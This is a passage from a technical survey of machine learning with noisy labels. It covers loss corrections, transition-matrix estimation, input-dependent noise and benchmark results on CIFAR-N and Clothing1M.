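Only the differences within a row affect which student is best. Disagreeing with a positive mark gives a loss 2.6 higher than agreeing with it, and disagreeing with a negative mark gives a loss 1.4 higher. These differences are in the ratio 0.65 to 0.35, so the student can train on the noisy labels as they are if each error on an example marked positive is weighted by 0.65 and each error on one marked negative by 0.35.

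This is the second method of Natarajan and colleagues. The weight on examples marked negative is

α* = (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2,

which is also the cut on η̃ that restores the decision boundary, and the weight on examples marked positive is 1 − α*. (The symbol has nothing to do with the contamination parameter α.) They prove that the weighted error on noisy labels equals J/2 times the ordinary error on clean labels, plus a constant that is the same for every classifier.

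The weights are never negative, so any convex loss stays convex, and most training software already accepts a weight for each class. The method corrects the boundary but not the probabilities. Under weighted log loss, an example with a clean probability of 0.9 gets an output of 0.69. The method also doesn't protect a model that is too simple. When the flip rates are equal, the weights are too, and the method is the same as ordinary training, which fails on Long and Servedio's data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) later extended both methods to goals other than ordinary accuracy, including balanced accuracy.

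In the original experiments, the unbiased logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy on an artificial data set that a straight line can separate, even with 40% of the labels in each class flipped. On a harder artificial set, a weighted support vector machine scored 90.8% with clean labels, 90.6% with 20% flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. The two classes had equal flip rates here, so their weights were also equal and the machine was a noise-blind student. Its results are therefore evidence of how much noise an uncorrected student can tolerate.

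The test with unequal rates used six standard data sets with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the score of a classifier that always names the larger class:

| Data set | Unbiased logistic | Weighted SVM | Best of three rivals | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Diabetes | 75.5 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 65.1 |
| Thyroid | 80.3 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 69.8 |
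| German credit | 71.4 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 70.0 |
| Heart | 84.4 | 57.0 | 81.5 | 55.6 |
| Image | 82.6 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 57.0 |

The unbiased loss did best on four of the six. On those four, the weighted machine did about as well as a classifier that ignored its input. The unbiased loss was compared with other noise-tolerant methods but not with uncorrected logistic regression, so the table can't show how much the correction itself added.

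The flip rates were also chosen by cross-validation on noisy labels. This is risky when the true rates are unequal because, with enough data, ordinary accuracy on noisy labels is highest for a student that cuts η̃ at one half, the boundary the correction is supposed to move.

### Backward correction

With several classes, the table T of flip rates is known as the transition matrix. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Giorgio Patrini and colleagues describe two ways to use it, which they call backward and forward correction.

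Backward correction generalises the unbiased loss. It computes the ordinary loss of the student's output for each possible label, then multiplies this list of losses by the inverse of T to get the corrected losses. The average of the corrected loss over the supervisor's errors is again the clean loss, because T times its inverse is the identity.

The earlier supervisor labels 40% of lynxes "cat" and makes no other mistakes, so every image it labels "lynx" really is one. For those images, the corrected loss is 1.67 times the lynx loss minus 0.67 times the cat loss. The loss for images labelled "cat" or "fox" is unchanged, even though some of the "cat" images are really lynxes. The correction works without identifying these mislabelled lynxes, because the extra weight on the correctly labelled ones makes up for them and the subtracted cat loss cancels the pull toward "cat" that they create.

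Like the two-class version, the backward loss can be negative and can vary widely. If T is nearly singular, its inverse has very large entries. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming somewhat less noise.

### Forward correction

Forward correction changes the prediction and keeps the loss the same. The network outputs a probability for each true class. Multiplying these by T gives the probability of each noisy label, and an ordinary proper loss compares that prediction with the label the supervisor gave. After training, one discards T and uses the network's own output.

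In the two-class example, an output of u becomes a predicted noisy probability of 0.1 + 0.5u. Log loss is lowest when this equals η̃, and since η̃ is 0.1 + 0.5η, that happens when u equals η. The three losses behave quite differently for an output of 0.9:

| Loss | Marked positive | Marked negative | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Backward | −1.65 | 2.74 | no limit |
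| Forward | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Forward correction barely penalises a confident positive output when the supervisor marks the example negative, because the supervisor misses 40% of positives. The corrected loss on any example can't exceed 2.30 here, because the predicted probability that the supervisor marks an example positive never falls below 0.1.

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. The expected forward loss has the same minimiser as the clean loss if the network can express η. Otherwise, the best student under forward correction may differ from the best on clean labels.

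Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by flipping labels between similar classes, such as 3 to 8 among digits, or cat to dog and back among photographs. For the digits and photographs below, each affected class lost 60% of its labels to another class. For the film reviews, 40% of one class and 5% of the other had the wrong label. Accuracies on clean test data are in per cent:

| Data | Clean labels | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, estimated T |
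|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 layers) | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
| Film reviews | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |

At 60% noise, forward correction with the true matrix recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. But this noise level favours correction, because most examples of an affected class have the wrong label, so a network that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would predict the wrong class. At 20% noise, the CIFAR-10 network scored 89.0% uncorrected, 89.9% with forward correction and 84.4% with backward correction. In the film reviews, which are the closest to the usual two-class problem, the flip rates move the uncorrected threshold on η from 0.5 to 0.82, and correcting for this recovered 13 of the 16 lost points.

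The gains were much smaller on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. The team estimated T from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a clean label. Uncorrected training scored 68.9%, backward correction 69.1% and forward correction 69.8%. The clean labels helped far more as training data than for estimating T. Training on them alone scored 75.2%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on them raised its score to 80.4%.

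### Corrected training when the true matrix is known

Many researchers blamed poor estimates of T for such disappointing results. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving forward correction the true T. The network was at first more accurate than one trained without correction, but its accuracy then fell and ended at the same poor level.

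The cause is memorisation. Suppose the network fits each training label separately. For an example marked negative, the forward loss is −ln(0.9 − 0.5u), which is lowest at u = 0. For an example marked positive, the loss is lowest at u = 1. Uncorrected log loss has the same minima, so the network ends up with the same outputs with or without the correction. Forward correction only slows memorisation. When the output is 0.5, the gradient that lowers the score of an example marked negative has size 0.5 under ordinary log loss and 0.19 under forward correction.

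Feng and colleagues then limited the network's ability to memorise by training only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network. Forward correction now improved accuracy, mainly at high noise levels, and more consistently improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The theory predicts this for symmetric noise, which leaves the most likely class unchanged but distorts every probability.

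For the same reason, accuracy under symmetric noise is a poor test of correction. In the CIFAR-10 results that Feng and colleagues list, forward correction raises accuracy from 79.4% to 79.8% under 50% symmetric noise, and from 85.0% to 87.2% when 40% of labels are flipped to similar classes. On Clothing1M, a technique that blends pairs of training images scores 71.3% alone and 72.2% with forward correction and pretraining. DivideMix, which tries to separate clean labels from wrong ones during training, scores 74.8%.

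Transition matrices are still used. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a network with forward correction, then repairs the observed labels by blending them with the network's predictions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses an estimated matrix to calibrate a network's confidence.

### What noisy labels reveal about the flip rates

The true matrix of flip rates is known only when an experimenter has added the noise. A supervisor's flip rates have to be estimated, and the noisy labels only partly determine them.

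When a student has learned η̃ exactly and its outputs run from 0.1 to 0.6, the supervisor may be perfect or have flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, as in the earlier example. For any ρ− between 0 and 0.1 and any ρ+ between 0 and 0.4, (η̃ − ρ−)/J lies between 0 and 1 for every input, so it is a valid clean probability, and together with those rates it reproduces η̃ exactly. All these pairs of rates therefore fit the data equally well, and no other pair that sums to less than one does.

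The data therefore put an upper limit on each flip rate but no lower limit above zero. These limits still narrow down the boundary, because the correct cut on η̃, (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2, ranges only from 0.30 to 0.55 within the rectangle. For any rates in the rectangle, an example with a score above 0.55 is more likely positive than negative, and one below 0.30 is more likely negative. The noisy labels don't contain enough information to classify the examples in between.

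### Anchor points and mutual irreducibility

An anchor point is an input that certainly belongs to one class. If the data include one for each class, the highest value of η̃ is 1 − ρ+ and the lowest is ρ−, so

ρ+ = 1 − max η̃ and ρ− = min η̃.

This selects the noisiest corner of the rectangle. Nobody has to know the anchor points in advance, because they are the inputs with the most extreme scores.

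Menon and colleagues tested the idea by estimating both rates from a student's outputs and using the estimates to set the cutoff. With true rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the error on spam detection was 10.8%, compared with 10.3% for a cutoff based on the true rates. For distinguishing handwritten digits, the errors were 4.06% and 4.05%. The cutoff depends only on the difference between the rates, so two estimates that are wrong in the same direction do little harm.

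However, estimates that rely on the extremes of a fitted function can easily go wrong. A linear logistic model can output values close to 0 and 1 even when η̃ never gets that close, which makes a noisy supervisor look perfect. Menon and colleagues recommend a flexible model and suggest replacing the maximum and minimum with the 99th and 1st percentiles, so that a single badly estimated input can't determine a rate.

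When there are several classes, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they choose as an anchor point the image with the highest predicted probability of that label, or one near the top, and use the network's predictions for it as that class's row of T. They then retrain with the corrected loss. The estimated matrices in the table above come from this procedure. It can fail, as it did on CIFAR-100, where the result was 15.9% with correction and 17.1% without. Patrini and colleagues suggest that the small number of images per class made estimation hard. The noise level also makes the search for anchor points fail, because 60% of beavers get the label "dolphin" and 60% of dolphins get the label "otter". The images most likely to carry the label "dolphin" are therefore beavers, so the procedure uses the beavers' row as the dolphins' row.

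*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single anchor point with a group of examples. For each class, a student trained on half the data selects a small group from the other half in which that label is as common as possible. The label shares within each group then estimate the flip rates. The student only needs to rank examples well to select the group, and noise-blind training provides that ranking.

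Suppose the group contains 500 examples and 95% of them are true positives. The supervisor is then expected to mark 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 57.5% of the group positive, which gives an estimate of 0.425 for ρ+ instead of 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.02. A smaller, purer group would reduce the bias but increase the random error. In experiments on digit images and a letter data set, the error of this method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the single-point method levelled off.

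*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) states the underlying assumption without reference to individual points. It calls two classes mutually irreducible if neither one's distribution of inputs is a mixture that contains some of the other's. For example, one can't describe the positives as "10% ordinary negatives and 90% something else", or the negatives in the corresponding way. This is equivalent to η coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, so no input's class has to be completely certain.

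Their motivating case is a detector for nuclear materials that has to tell neutrons from gamma rays. Fission produces both, and background radiation adds more, so nobody can collect a pure sample of either to use as cleanly labeled data.

Two bell curves with different centres are mutually irreducible if they have the same width, because moving far enough to either side makes one class arbitrarily close to certain. This fails when the widths differ. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The positives are spread widely enough that η never falls below 0.20. Even with a perfect supervisor, the anchor-point formula would give an estimate that 20% of negatives are mislabelled. If the positives' mean moves to 4, this false estimate drops to about 3%.

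Blanchard and colleagues prove that mutual irreducibility is enough to determine the rates when they sum to less than one in their version of the noise model. They also show that it is necessary in the sense that any procedure must return the mutually irreducible solution if it always returns an answer, treats the two classes alike, responds continuously to changes in the noise and gives stable answers under slight contamination. That solution is therefore the natural default, but the assumption may still be false for a particular task.

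### A correction that makes the boundary worse

Suppose a supervisor flips 20% of the labels in each class. The student's input leaves out some relevant information, and the task has some certain negatives but no certain positives, with η never above 0.7. Because the flip rates are equal, a noise-blind student that has learned η̃ already has the correct boundary.

The scores run from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. Someone who assumes anchor points for both classes will correctly estimate ρ− as 0.2 but will estimate ρ+ as 0.38, nearly twice its true value. These estimates put the cut on η̃ at (1 − 0.38 + 0.2)/2 = 0.41, which corresponds to 0.35 on η. An example with a clean probability of 0.4 has a score of 0.44, so the "corrected" student calls it positive and is wrong 60% of the time. Without correction, the student would be wrong 40% of the time.

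The estimated rates stretch η to fill the range from 0 to 1, whatever the true rates are. The resulting cut on η falls at the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, (η_min + η_max)/2. The uncorrected cut is |ρ+ − ρ−|/(2J) away from one half, so the correction improves the boundary only if the midpoint is closer to one half than that. If the flip rates in this example were 0.4 and 0.1, the correction would help, because it would move the cut from 0.8 to 0.35.

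Natarajan and colleagues found their methods fairly robust when they deliberately supplied rates that were off by up to 0.4. But a misplaced boundary misclassifies few examples when most are clear-cut. The choice of rates matters most for ambiguous examples, and a task with only ambiguous examples has no anchor points for estimating the rates.

### Checking a small sample

A few hundred clean labels avoid most of these difficulties. If someone randomly samples 100 true positives and 100 true negatives and counts the supervisor's mistakes in each group, the standard errors for flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1 are about 0.05 and 0.03. The correct cut on η̃ is then 0.35, compared with 0.5 without correction. The estimated cut has a standard error of about 0.03, so it will usually fall between 0.29 and 0.41.

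It is often easier to check a sample of examples marked positive and a sample of those marked negative. The shares of wrong marks in these samples give the contamination parameters, which have to be converted into flip rates. Suppose 35% of all examples are marked positive, and checking shows that 1/7 of the positive marks and 4/13 of the negative marks are wrong. Truly positive examples marked positive make up 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 of all examples, and those marked negative make up 0.65 × 4/13 = 0.20. The flip rate for positives is therefore 0.20/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.4.

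If the goal is only a decision boundary, one can skip estimating the flip rates and choose the threshold on the student's score that makes the fewest errors on the checked examples. This doesn't require the noise to be class-conditional.

### Several labellers

Statisticians can also estimate flip rates without clean labels if several people or programs label the same examples and their errors are independent given the true label. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979 for cases where doctors assess the same patients and sometimes disagree.

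Two labellers are not enough to estimate the flip rates. Their labels form four patterns whose frequencies add up to one, so only three of the frequencies are independent. The five unknowns are two flip rates for each labeller and the true share of positives. Three labellers give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is generally enough to determine them, except for which class is which.

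Agreement between labellers provides information about their reliability. If their errors are independent given the truth, two labellers can agree more often than chance only if both their marks depend on the truth. The covariance of A's and B's marks is π(1 − π)J_A·J_B, where π is the share of items that are truly positive and J_A and J_B are the labellers' Youden indices. Dividing A's covariance with a third labeller, C, by B's covariance with C gives J_A/J_B, the reliability of A relative to B.

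Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote. It measures each labeller's flip rates against that guess, uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each example is positive, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose three labellers each flip positives at a rate of 0.4 and negatives at a rate of 0.1, the classes are equally common, and one labeller marks an example positive while the other two mark it negative. A true positive produces this pattern with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, and a true negative with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The example is therefore 54% likely to be positive, because these labellers mislabel positives much more often than negatives.

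If the labellers tend to make the same errors, the method underestimates their error rates because it counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. When B copies A, the best-fitting solution is one in which neither is ever wrong. A milder form of the problem arises whenever some examples are harder than others. Suppose three labellers are always right on the easy half of the examples and each is independently wrong on 40% of the hard half. Each has a true error rate of 20%. But any two of them are wrong together on 8% of examples, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall, and with equally common classes the method estimates their error rates at only 14%.

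## When errors depend on the input

Class-conditional noise requires a supervisor to be equally reliable on every example of a class. Angluin and Laird give a small example of what can go wrong otherwise. There are only two inputs, a and b, which make up 10% and 90% of the data, and both are truly positive. The supervisor mislabels a 60% of the time and b 48% of the time. The true rule calls both inputs positive, so it disagrees with every wrong label:

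0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.492.

A false rule that calls a negative and b positive disagrees with the right labels on a and the wrong labels on b:

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.472.

Although fewer than half the labels are wrong, a student that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels will tend to pick the false one, and more data makes this more likely. Vladimir Vapnik had already shown that this method finds the rule that best predicts the noisy labels, even if the error rate varies from example to example, but here that rule is not the true one.

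The problem comes entirely from a, where most labels are wrong. If the supervisor got a wrong only 49% of the time, the true rule would win, 0.481 to 0.483, even though the flip rates for a and b would still differ. So noise that is not class-conditional can leave the boundary unchanged.

Both inputs in the original example are positive, so neither should rank above the other. Suppose we add a negative input that the supervisor mislabels 45% of the time. A student that learns the noisy probabilities will score the negative input at 0.45 and the positive input a at 0.40, so it will rank the negative above the positive.

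### Equal flip rates that vary with the input

Suppose that at each input the supervisor is equally likely to flip a positive and a negative, but that this shared rate, q(x), differs between inputs. A blurred photograph might have a rate of 0.4 and a sharp one a rate of 0.05. The general formula for the noisy probability then simplifies to

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2q(x)) · (η(x) − 1/2).

If q(x) is below one half everywhere, the first factor on the right is positive, so η̃ and η are always on the same side of one half and the decision boundary doesn't move. Menon and colleagues proved this in 2016 and also bounded the effect of imperfect training. If a classifier's error on noisy labels exceeds the lowest possible by r, its error on clean labels exceeds the lowest possible by at most r/(1 − 2q_max), where q_max is the highest flip rate at any input. The boundary result requires a flexible model.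 A linear student may learn a different boundary, because the noise reduces the influence of inputs with high flip rates on the fit.

The ranking can still change, because the factor 1 − 2q(x) can shrink one example's score more than another's. Menon and colleagues give an example in which q(x) is half of η(x), so that η̃ = η(3/2 − η). An input with η = 0.7 gets a noisy probability of 0.56, and one with η = 0.9 gets 0.54. Both are on the correct side of one half, but in the wrong order. Class-conditional noise with unequal rates preserves the order but moves the boundary.

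Balanced error is also unreliable here, although it is robust to class-conditional noise. To accept every example with η above a cutoff t, the student would need a cutoff on η̃ of t + q(x)(1 − 2t), where q(x) is the flip rate. For t = 0.2, this is 0.26 where the flip rate is 0.1 and 0.44 where it is 0.4. A single cutoff works for all inputs only when t = 1/2.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two classes, equal flip rates below one half are also necessary to preserve the boundary for all possible clean probabilities. With more classes, the noise at each input must be symmetric, though its rate can vary between inputs. When the input determines the class, the correct label only has to be more likely than each wrong one at every input. With two classes, ρ+ and ρ− can then differ from each other and vary between inputs, as long as both stay below one half. This also preserves the ranking,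 because every positive has a noisy probability above one half and every negative has one below it.

### When the ranking survives

For tasks that are not clear-cut, Menon and colleagues give four conditions under which the order of examples is safe:

- the flip rates depend on the input only through a score that puts examples in their true order, such as η itself;
- neither flip rate falls as η approaches one half from either side;
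- the difference ρ+ − ρ− never increases as the score rises;
- the two rates sum to less than one at every input.

Whenever η(x) is below η(x′), η̃(x) is then below η̃(x′). Class-conditional noise is the special case in which both rates are constant.

For example, an examiner might mark 40% of toss-up essays wrongly and make fewer mistakes as the right verdict becomes more obvious, down to none on certain cases. If the rate falls in a straight line and is the same for both classes, the noisy probabilities are:

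| Clean probability η | Flip rate | Noisy probability η̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

Between the last two rows, η moves away from one half, and the noise pulls η̃ less strongly toward one half. Both changes raise η̃, so the order can't reverse.

The condition on the difference between the rates is less obvious. Suppose a supervisor accepts half of the negatives whose η is at most one half and makes no other mistakes. An example with η = 0.4 gets a noisy probability of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and one with η = 0.6 keeps its 0.6, so the less promising example ranks higher. If the supervisor instead rejects half of the positives whose η is at most one half, the two examples get 0.2 and 0.6. Their order is preserved because these errors only push unpromising examples further down.

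Menon and colleagues also extend the link between noisy and clean AUC to this kind of noise:

shortfall in clean AUC ≤ π̃(1 − π̃) / (J_min · π(1 − π)) × shortfall in noisy AUC.

J_min is the smallest value of J(x) = 1 − ρ+(x) − ρ−(x) over all inputs, and each shortfall is measured from the best possible AUC. For class-conditional noise, J is the same for every input and the two sides are equal.

In an experiment with handwritten 6s and 7s, researchers first removed the digits that a linear classifier found hard to separate, then flipped labels more often near the dividing line. They trained two students without using the flip rates. One was a linear model with squared loss. The other, called the Isotron, alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a rising curve that turns the score into a probability. With 30% of labels flipped, the linear model classified 94.5% of clean test digits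 correctly and the Isotron 95.7%. With 45% flipped, the figures were 68.7% and 80.9%. The earlier guarantee for squared loss in a linear model does not apply here, because η̃ is no longer a linear function of η. The Isotron can fit the new curve as long as that curve rises.

Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, study another model of errors near the boundary, suggested by Shai Ben-David. The labeller judges each case by its neighbours, so the chance of a positive label is the share of true positives among all cases within some distance r. If the true rule is a threshold on a single feature, this chance never falls as the feature rises, so it is at least as high for every positive as for every negative. But the boundary can move. If cases are three times as dense above the threshold as below it, a negative just below the threshold has mostly positive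 neighbours and is mislabelled up to three quarters of the time. Positive and negative labels are then equally common at r/2 below the true threshold. For some more complicated rules, labels of this kind cannot identify the true rule.

With one-sided labelling, the ranking can easily fail when errors depend on something other than difficulty. The disease register from earlier never lists a healthy person as ill, so a person's noisy probability is η(x) times the chance that the register lists an ill person with the same x. Suppose it lists 20% of ill young people and 70% of ill old people. A young person who is 60% likely to be ill then has a noisy probability of 0.12, which is lower than the 0.21 for an old person who is 30% likely to be ill.

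Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, describe the same problem in computer security, where blocklists contain mostly well-known types of attack. Their remedy requires a confidence that each listed case is truly positive. In training, each listed case is weighted by this confidence divided by its estimated chance of being listed. If the young person above appears in the register, the weight is 0.6/0.12 = 5, which makes up for the four similar patients the register misses. The confidences don't have to be accurate probabilities. If they are any strictly increasing function of η, minimising the corrected AUC loss still gives the best ranking in the long run.

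### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues introduce a measure of how much the noisy labels reveal about the right classification at a single input. With two classes, the relative signal strength is

(η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this ratio is negative. It compares how clearly the noisy labels favour one class with how clearly the clean labels do. It is zero wherever the two favour different classes.

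Under symmetric noise, the strength is 1 − 2q at every input. Under class-conditional noise with unequal rates, it is

J − (ρ+ − ρ−) / (2η(x) − 1),

again with negative values replaced by zero. The next table compares a symmetric flip rate of 0.25 with flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1. J is 0.5 in both cases.

| Clean probability η | η̃, symmetric | Strength, symmetric | η̃, unequal | Strength, unequal |
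|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.875 |

The unequal rates favour negative labels, so they weaken the signal for positives and strengthen it for negatives. A relative signal strength above one means that the noisy labels favour the right class more clearly than clean labels would. The example at η = 0.7 has a strength of zero, but it still ranks correctly between the examples at 0.9 and 0.3. Relative signal strength therefore measures the risk to the decision boundary, and the ranking can be perfect even where the strength is zero.

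With several classes, the measure takes the gap between the highest noisy probability and each other class's noisy probability, divides it by the corresponding gap in the clean probabilities, and keeps the smallest ratio as the strength. If an image certainly shows a cat and its noisy probabilities are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for lynx and 0.1 for fox, the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3. The strength is zero if the class with the highest noisy probability is not the one with the highest clean probability.

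### What no method can repair

Suppose that inputs with a relative signal strength above κ make up at least a share 1 − ε of the data. There are K classes and n noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every training method there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible by at least

ε(K − 1)/K + c/(κ√n),

where c is a constant. They then consider a noise-blind student that chooses, from some family of classifiers, the one with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels. If the family contains the best classifier for those labels, the student's expected excess error is at most

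ε + C√V/(κ√n),

apart from logarithmic factors. C is another constant, and V is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of the family's richness that extends the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension to several classes.

The terms with n shrink as labels accumulate, but the terms with ε remain. Suppose a tenth of the answers to a mathematics test rely on a diagram, and the supervisor marks a random 60% of them right. The marks look the same whether all of these answers are right and the supervisor wrongly rejects 40%, or all are wrong and the supervisor wrongly accepts 60%. A student that accepts every such answer is wrong about all of them in the second case, and one that rejects them all is wrong about all of them in the first. Tossing a coin gives an error rate of one half on these answers in either case, and no method can guarantee better, which is why the lower bound for two classes contains ε/2.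 The student can't reliably recover the true ranking either, because the diagram answers belong at the top in one case and at the bottom in the other.

Jabbari and colleagues state the general principle that if two rules would produce the same noisy labels, no number of examples can distinguish them. The student's error can then be half the share of inputs on which the rules differ, or higher.

The upper bound holds because, where the signal strength exceeds κ, a poor choice of class raises the clean error by at most 1/κ times as much as it raises the noisy error, and training keeps the noisy error low. Elsewhere the student could be wrong every time, which adds at most ε to the clean error.

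The title *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* is fair for someone who knows only ε and κ about the noise. A correction can still help someone who has information that the noisy labels do not contain. For example, if the noise is known to be class-conditional with rates of 0.4 and 0.1, moving the cutoff fixes every mistake at η = 0.7, where the signal strength is zero.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion using the average noise rate. Their lower bound is proportional to that rate, and they infer that learning from noisy labels also requires clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. But the average rate can make a problem look harder than it is. With symmetric noise at 40%, the signal strength is 0.2 everywhere, so the student can overcome the noise with more labels. Zhu and colleagues also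 show that if weak signals become rare quickly enough as the strength approaches zero, the only error that more labels cannot remove comes from inputs where the noisy and clean top classes differ.

### Testing human labels

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes crowdsourced image labelling as a common source of class-conditional noise, because people confuse similar classes. It gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example of noise that varies with the input. However, the best-known data on crowdworkers' errors suggest that those errors also vary with the input.

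Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk relabel the training images of CIFAR-10, at a base rate of three cents for ten images. Three people labelled each image. The original labels serve as the truth, so anyone can check which of the new ones are wrong. The collection, CIFAR-10N, comes in several versions:

- three "random" sets, each with one worker's label per image, of which 17% to 18% are wrong;
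- an "aggregate" set decided by majority vote, with 9.0% wrong;
- a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, with 40.2% wrong.

In a companion set for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, one worker labeled each image, and 40.2% of the labels are wrong. Some of these errors are debatable. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tend to choose "man".

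If the three workers had erred independently at their average rates, all three would have been right on 55.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The worst set implies that they were all right on 59.8%, so the errors cluster on certain images. Some or all of this clustering could occur because some classes are harder than others, which class-conditional noise allows. Testing whether errors also depend on the image itself requires comparing images within a class.

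Wei and colleagues did this with the internal features of a network trained on clean labels. They grouped the images of each class into five clusters by similarity and counted the labels in each cluster. Under class-conditional noise, the five sets of counts for a class should match apart from chance. For comparison, they generated artificial labels with the same overall table of flip rates. The human labels differed from the artificial ones far more than repeated runs with artificial labels differed from each other (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The test repeats the clustering ten times on the same images, so the p-value overstates the certainty. The p-value also doesn't measure how much the dependence matters.

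A better guide to its importance is what happened when they trained the same kind of network on human and artificial labels. The two had the same table of flip rates, and the network used ordinary log loss. Accuracies on clean test images are in per cent:

| Labels | Share wrong | Trained on human labels | Trained on class-conditional labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aggregate | 9.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
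| CIFAR-10, first random set | 17.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

With clean labels, the network scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10. Majority-vote errors therefore lowered its accuracy by about five points, whereas class-conditional errors at the same rates would have lowered it by less than one. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human errors more readily, which they attribute to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. The gap nearly disappeared with DivideMix, the method designed to separate clean labels from wrong ones.

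The flip rates also depend on who labels the data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses another set of human labels, for the CIFAR-10 test images, in which a randomly chosen annotator is wrong only 5.1% of the time. Rates measured on one group of annotators may not hold for another, even on the same task.

*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that needs no clusters. Suppose a supervisor wrongly marks 40% of positives and 10% of negatives, and the classes are equally common. If the noise is class-conditional, even someone who knows every example's true class will mispredict 25% of the marks, the average of the two rates. No student can do better on marks it has not seen, because the input carries no information about them beyond the true class. If a student's error on held-out marks is clearly below 25%, the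 noise must depend on the input.

They applied the test to the clothing photographs in Clothing1M. Using flip rates estimated from a checked subset, they calculated that the lowest possible error in predicting the noisy labels would be 38.2% if the noise were class-conditional. A network trained on half of the images mispredicted only 16.1% of the noisy labels on the other half. According to their bound, the probability of such a result under class-conditional noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The bound assumes that the estimated flip rates are exact and the photographs independent, so an unrepresentative subset or near-duplicate pictures with copied labels would weaken it. Still, a gap of 22 points is hard to explain by estimation error alone.

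(Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, offer tests with a similar name but a different purpose. They check whether the two flip rates differ from each other, taking for granted that neither depends on the input.)

Errors that a network can predict also make early stopping less useful. Chen and colleagues created input-dependent noise by training a network on clean labels and then mislabelling the examples that were hardest for it to classify. Other networks fitted these errors more easily than uniform noise at the same rate, and their accuracy on clean test images peaked at a lower level. On handwritten digits, this accuracy began to fall almost as soon as training started.

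### Noise-blind training on human labels

Human errors clearly depend on the image, but this does permanent damage to a classifier only if the wrong label becomes the most likely one. Zhu and colleagues tested how a noise-blind student copes with CIFAR-N, using features that the noisy labels could not affect. They passed the images through DINOv2, a network that had learned to represent images without any labels, and trained a plain logistic regression on the resulting features. They set its few tuning parameters by cross-validation on the noisy labels. ProMix, the strongest earlier method on all four of these label sets, provides the comparison. Accuracies are in per cent:

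| Labels | Share wrong | Noise-blind student on DINOv2 features | ProMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aggregate | 9.0 | 98.69 | 97.65 |
| CIFAR-10, first random set | 17.2 | 98.80 | 97.39 |
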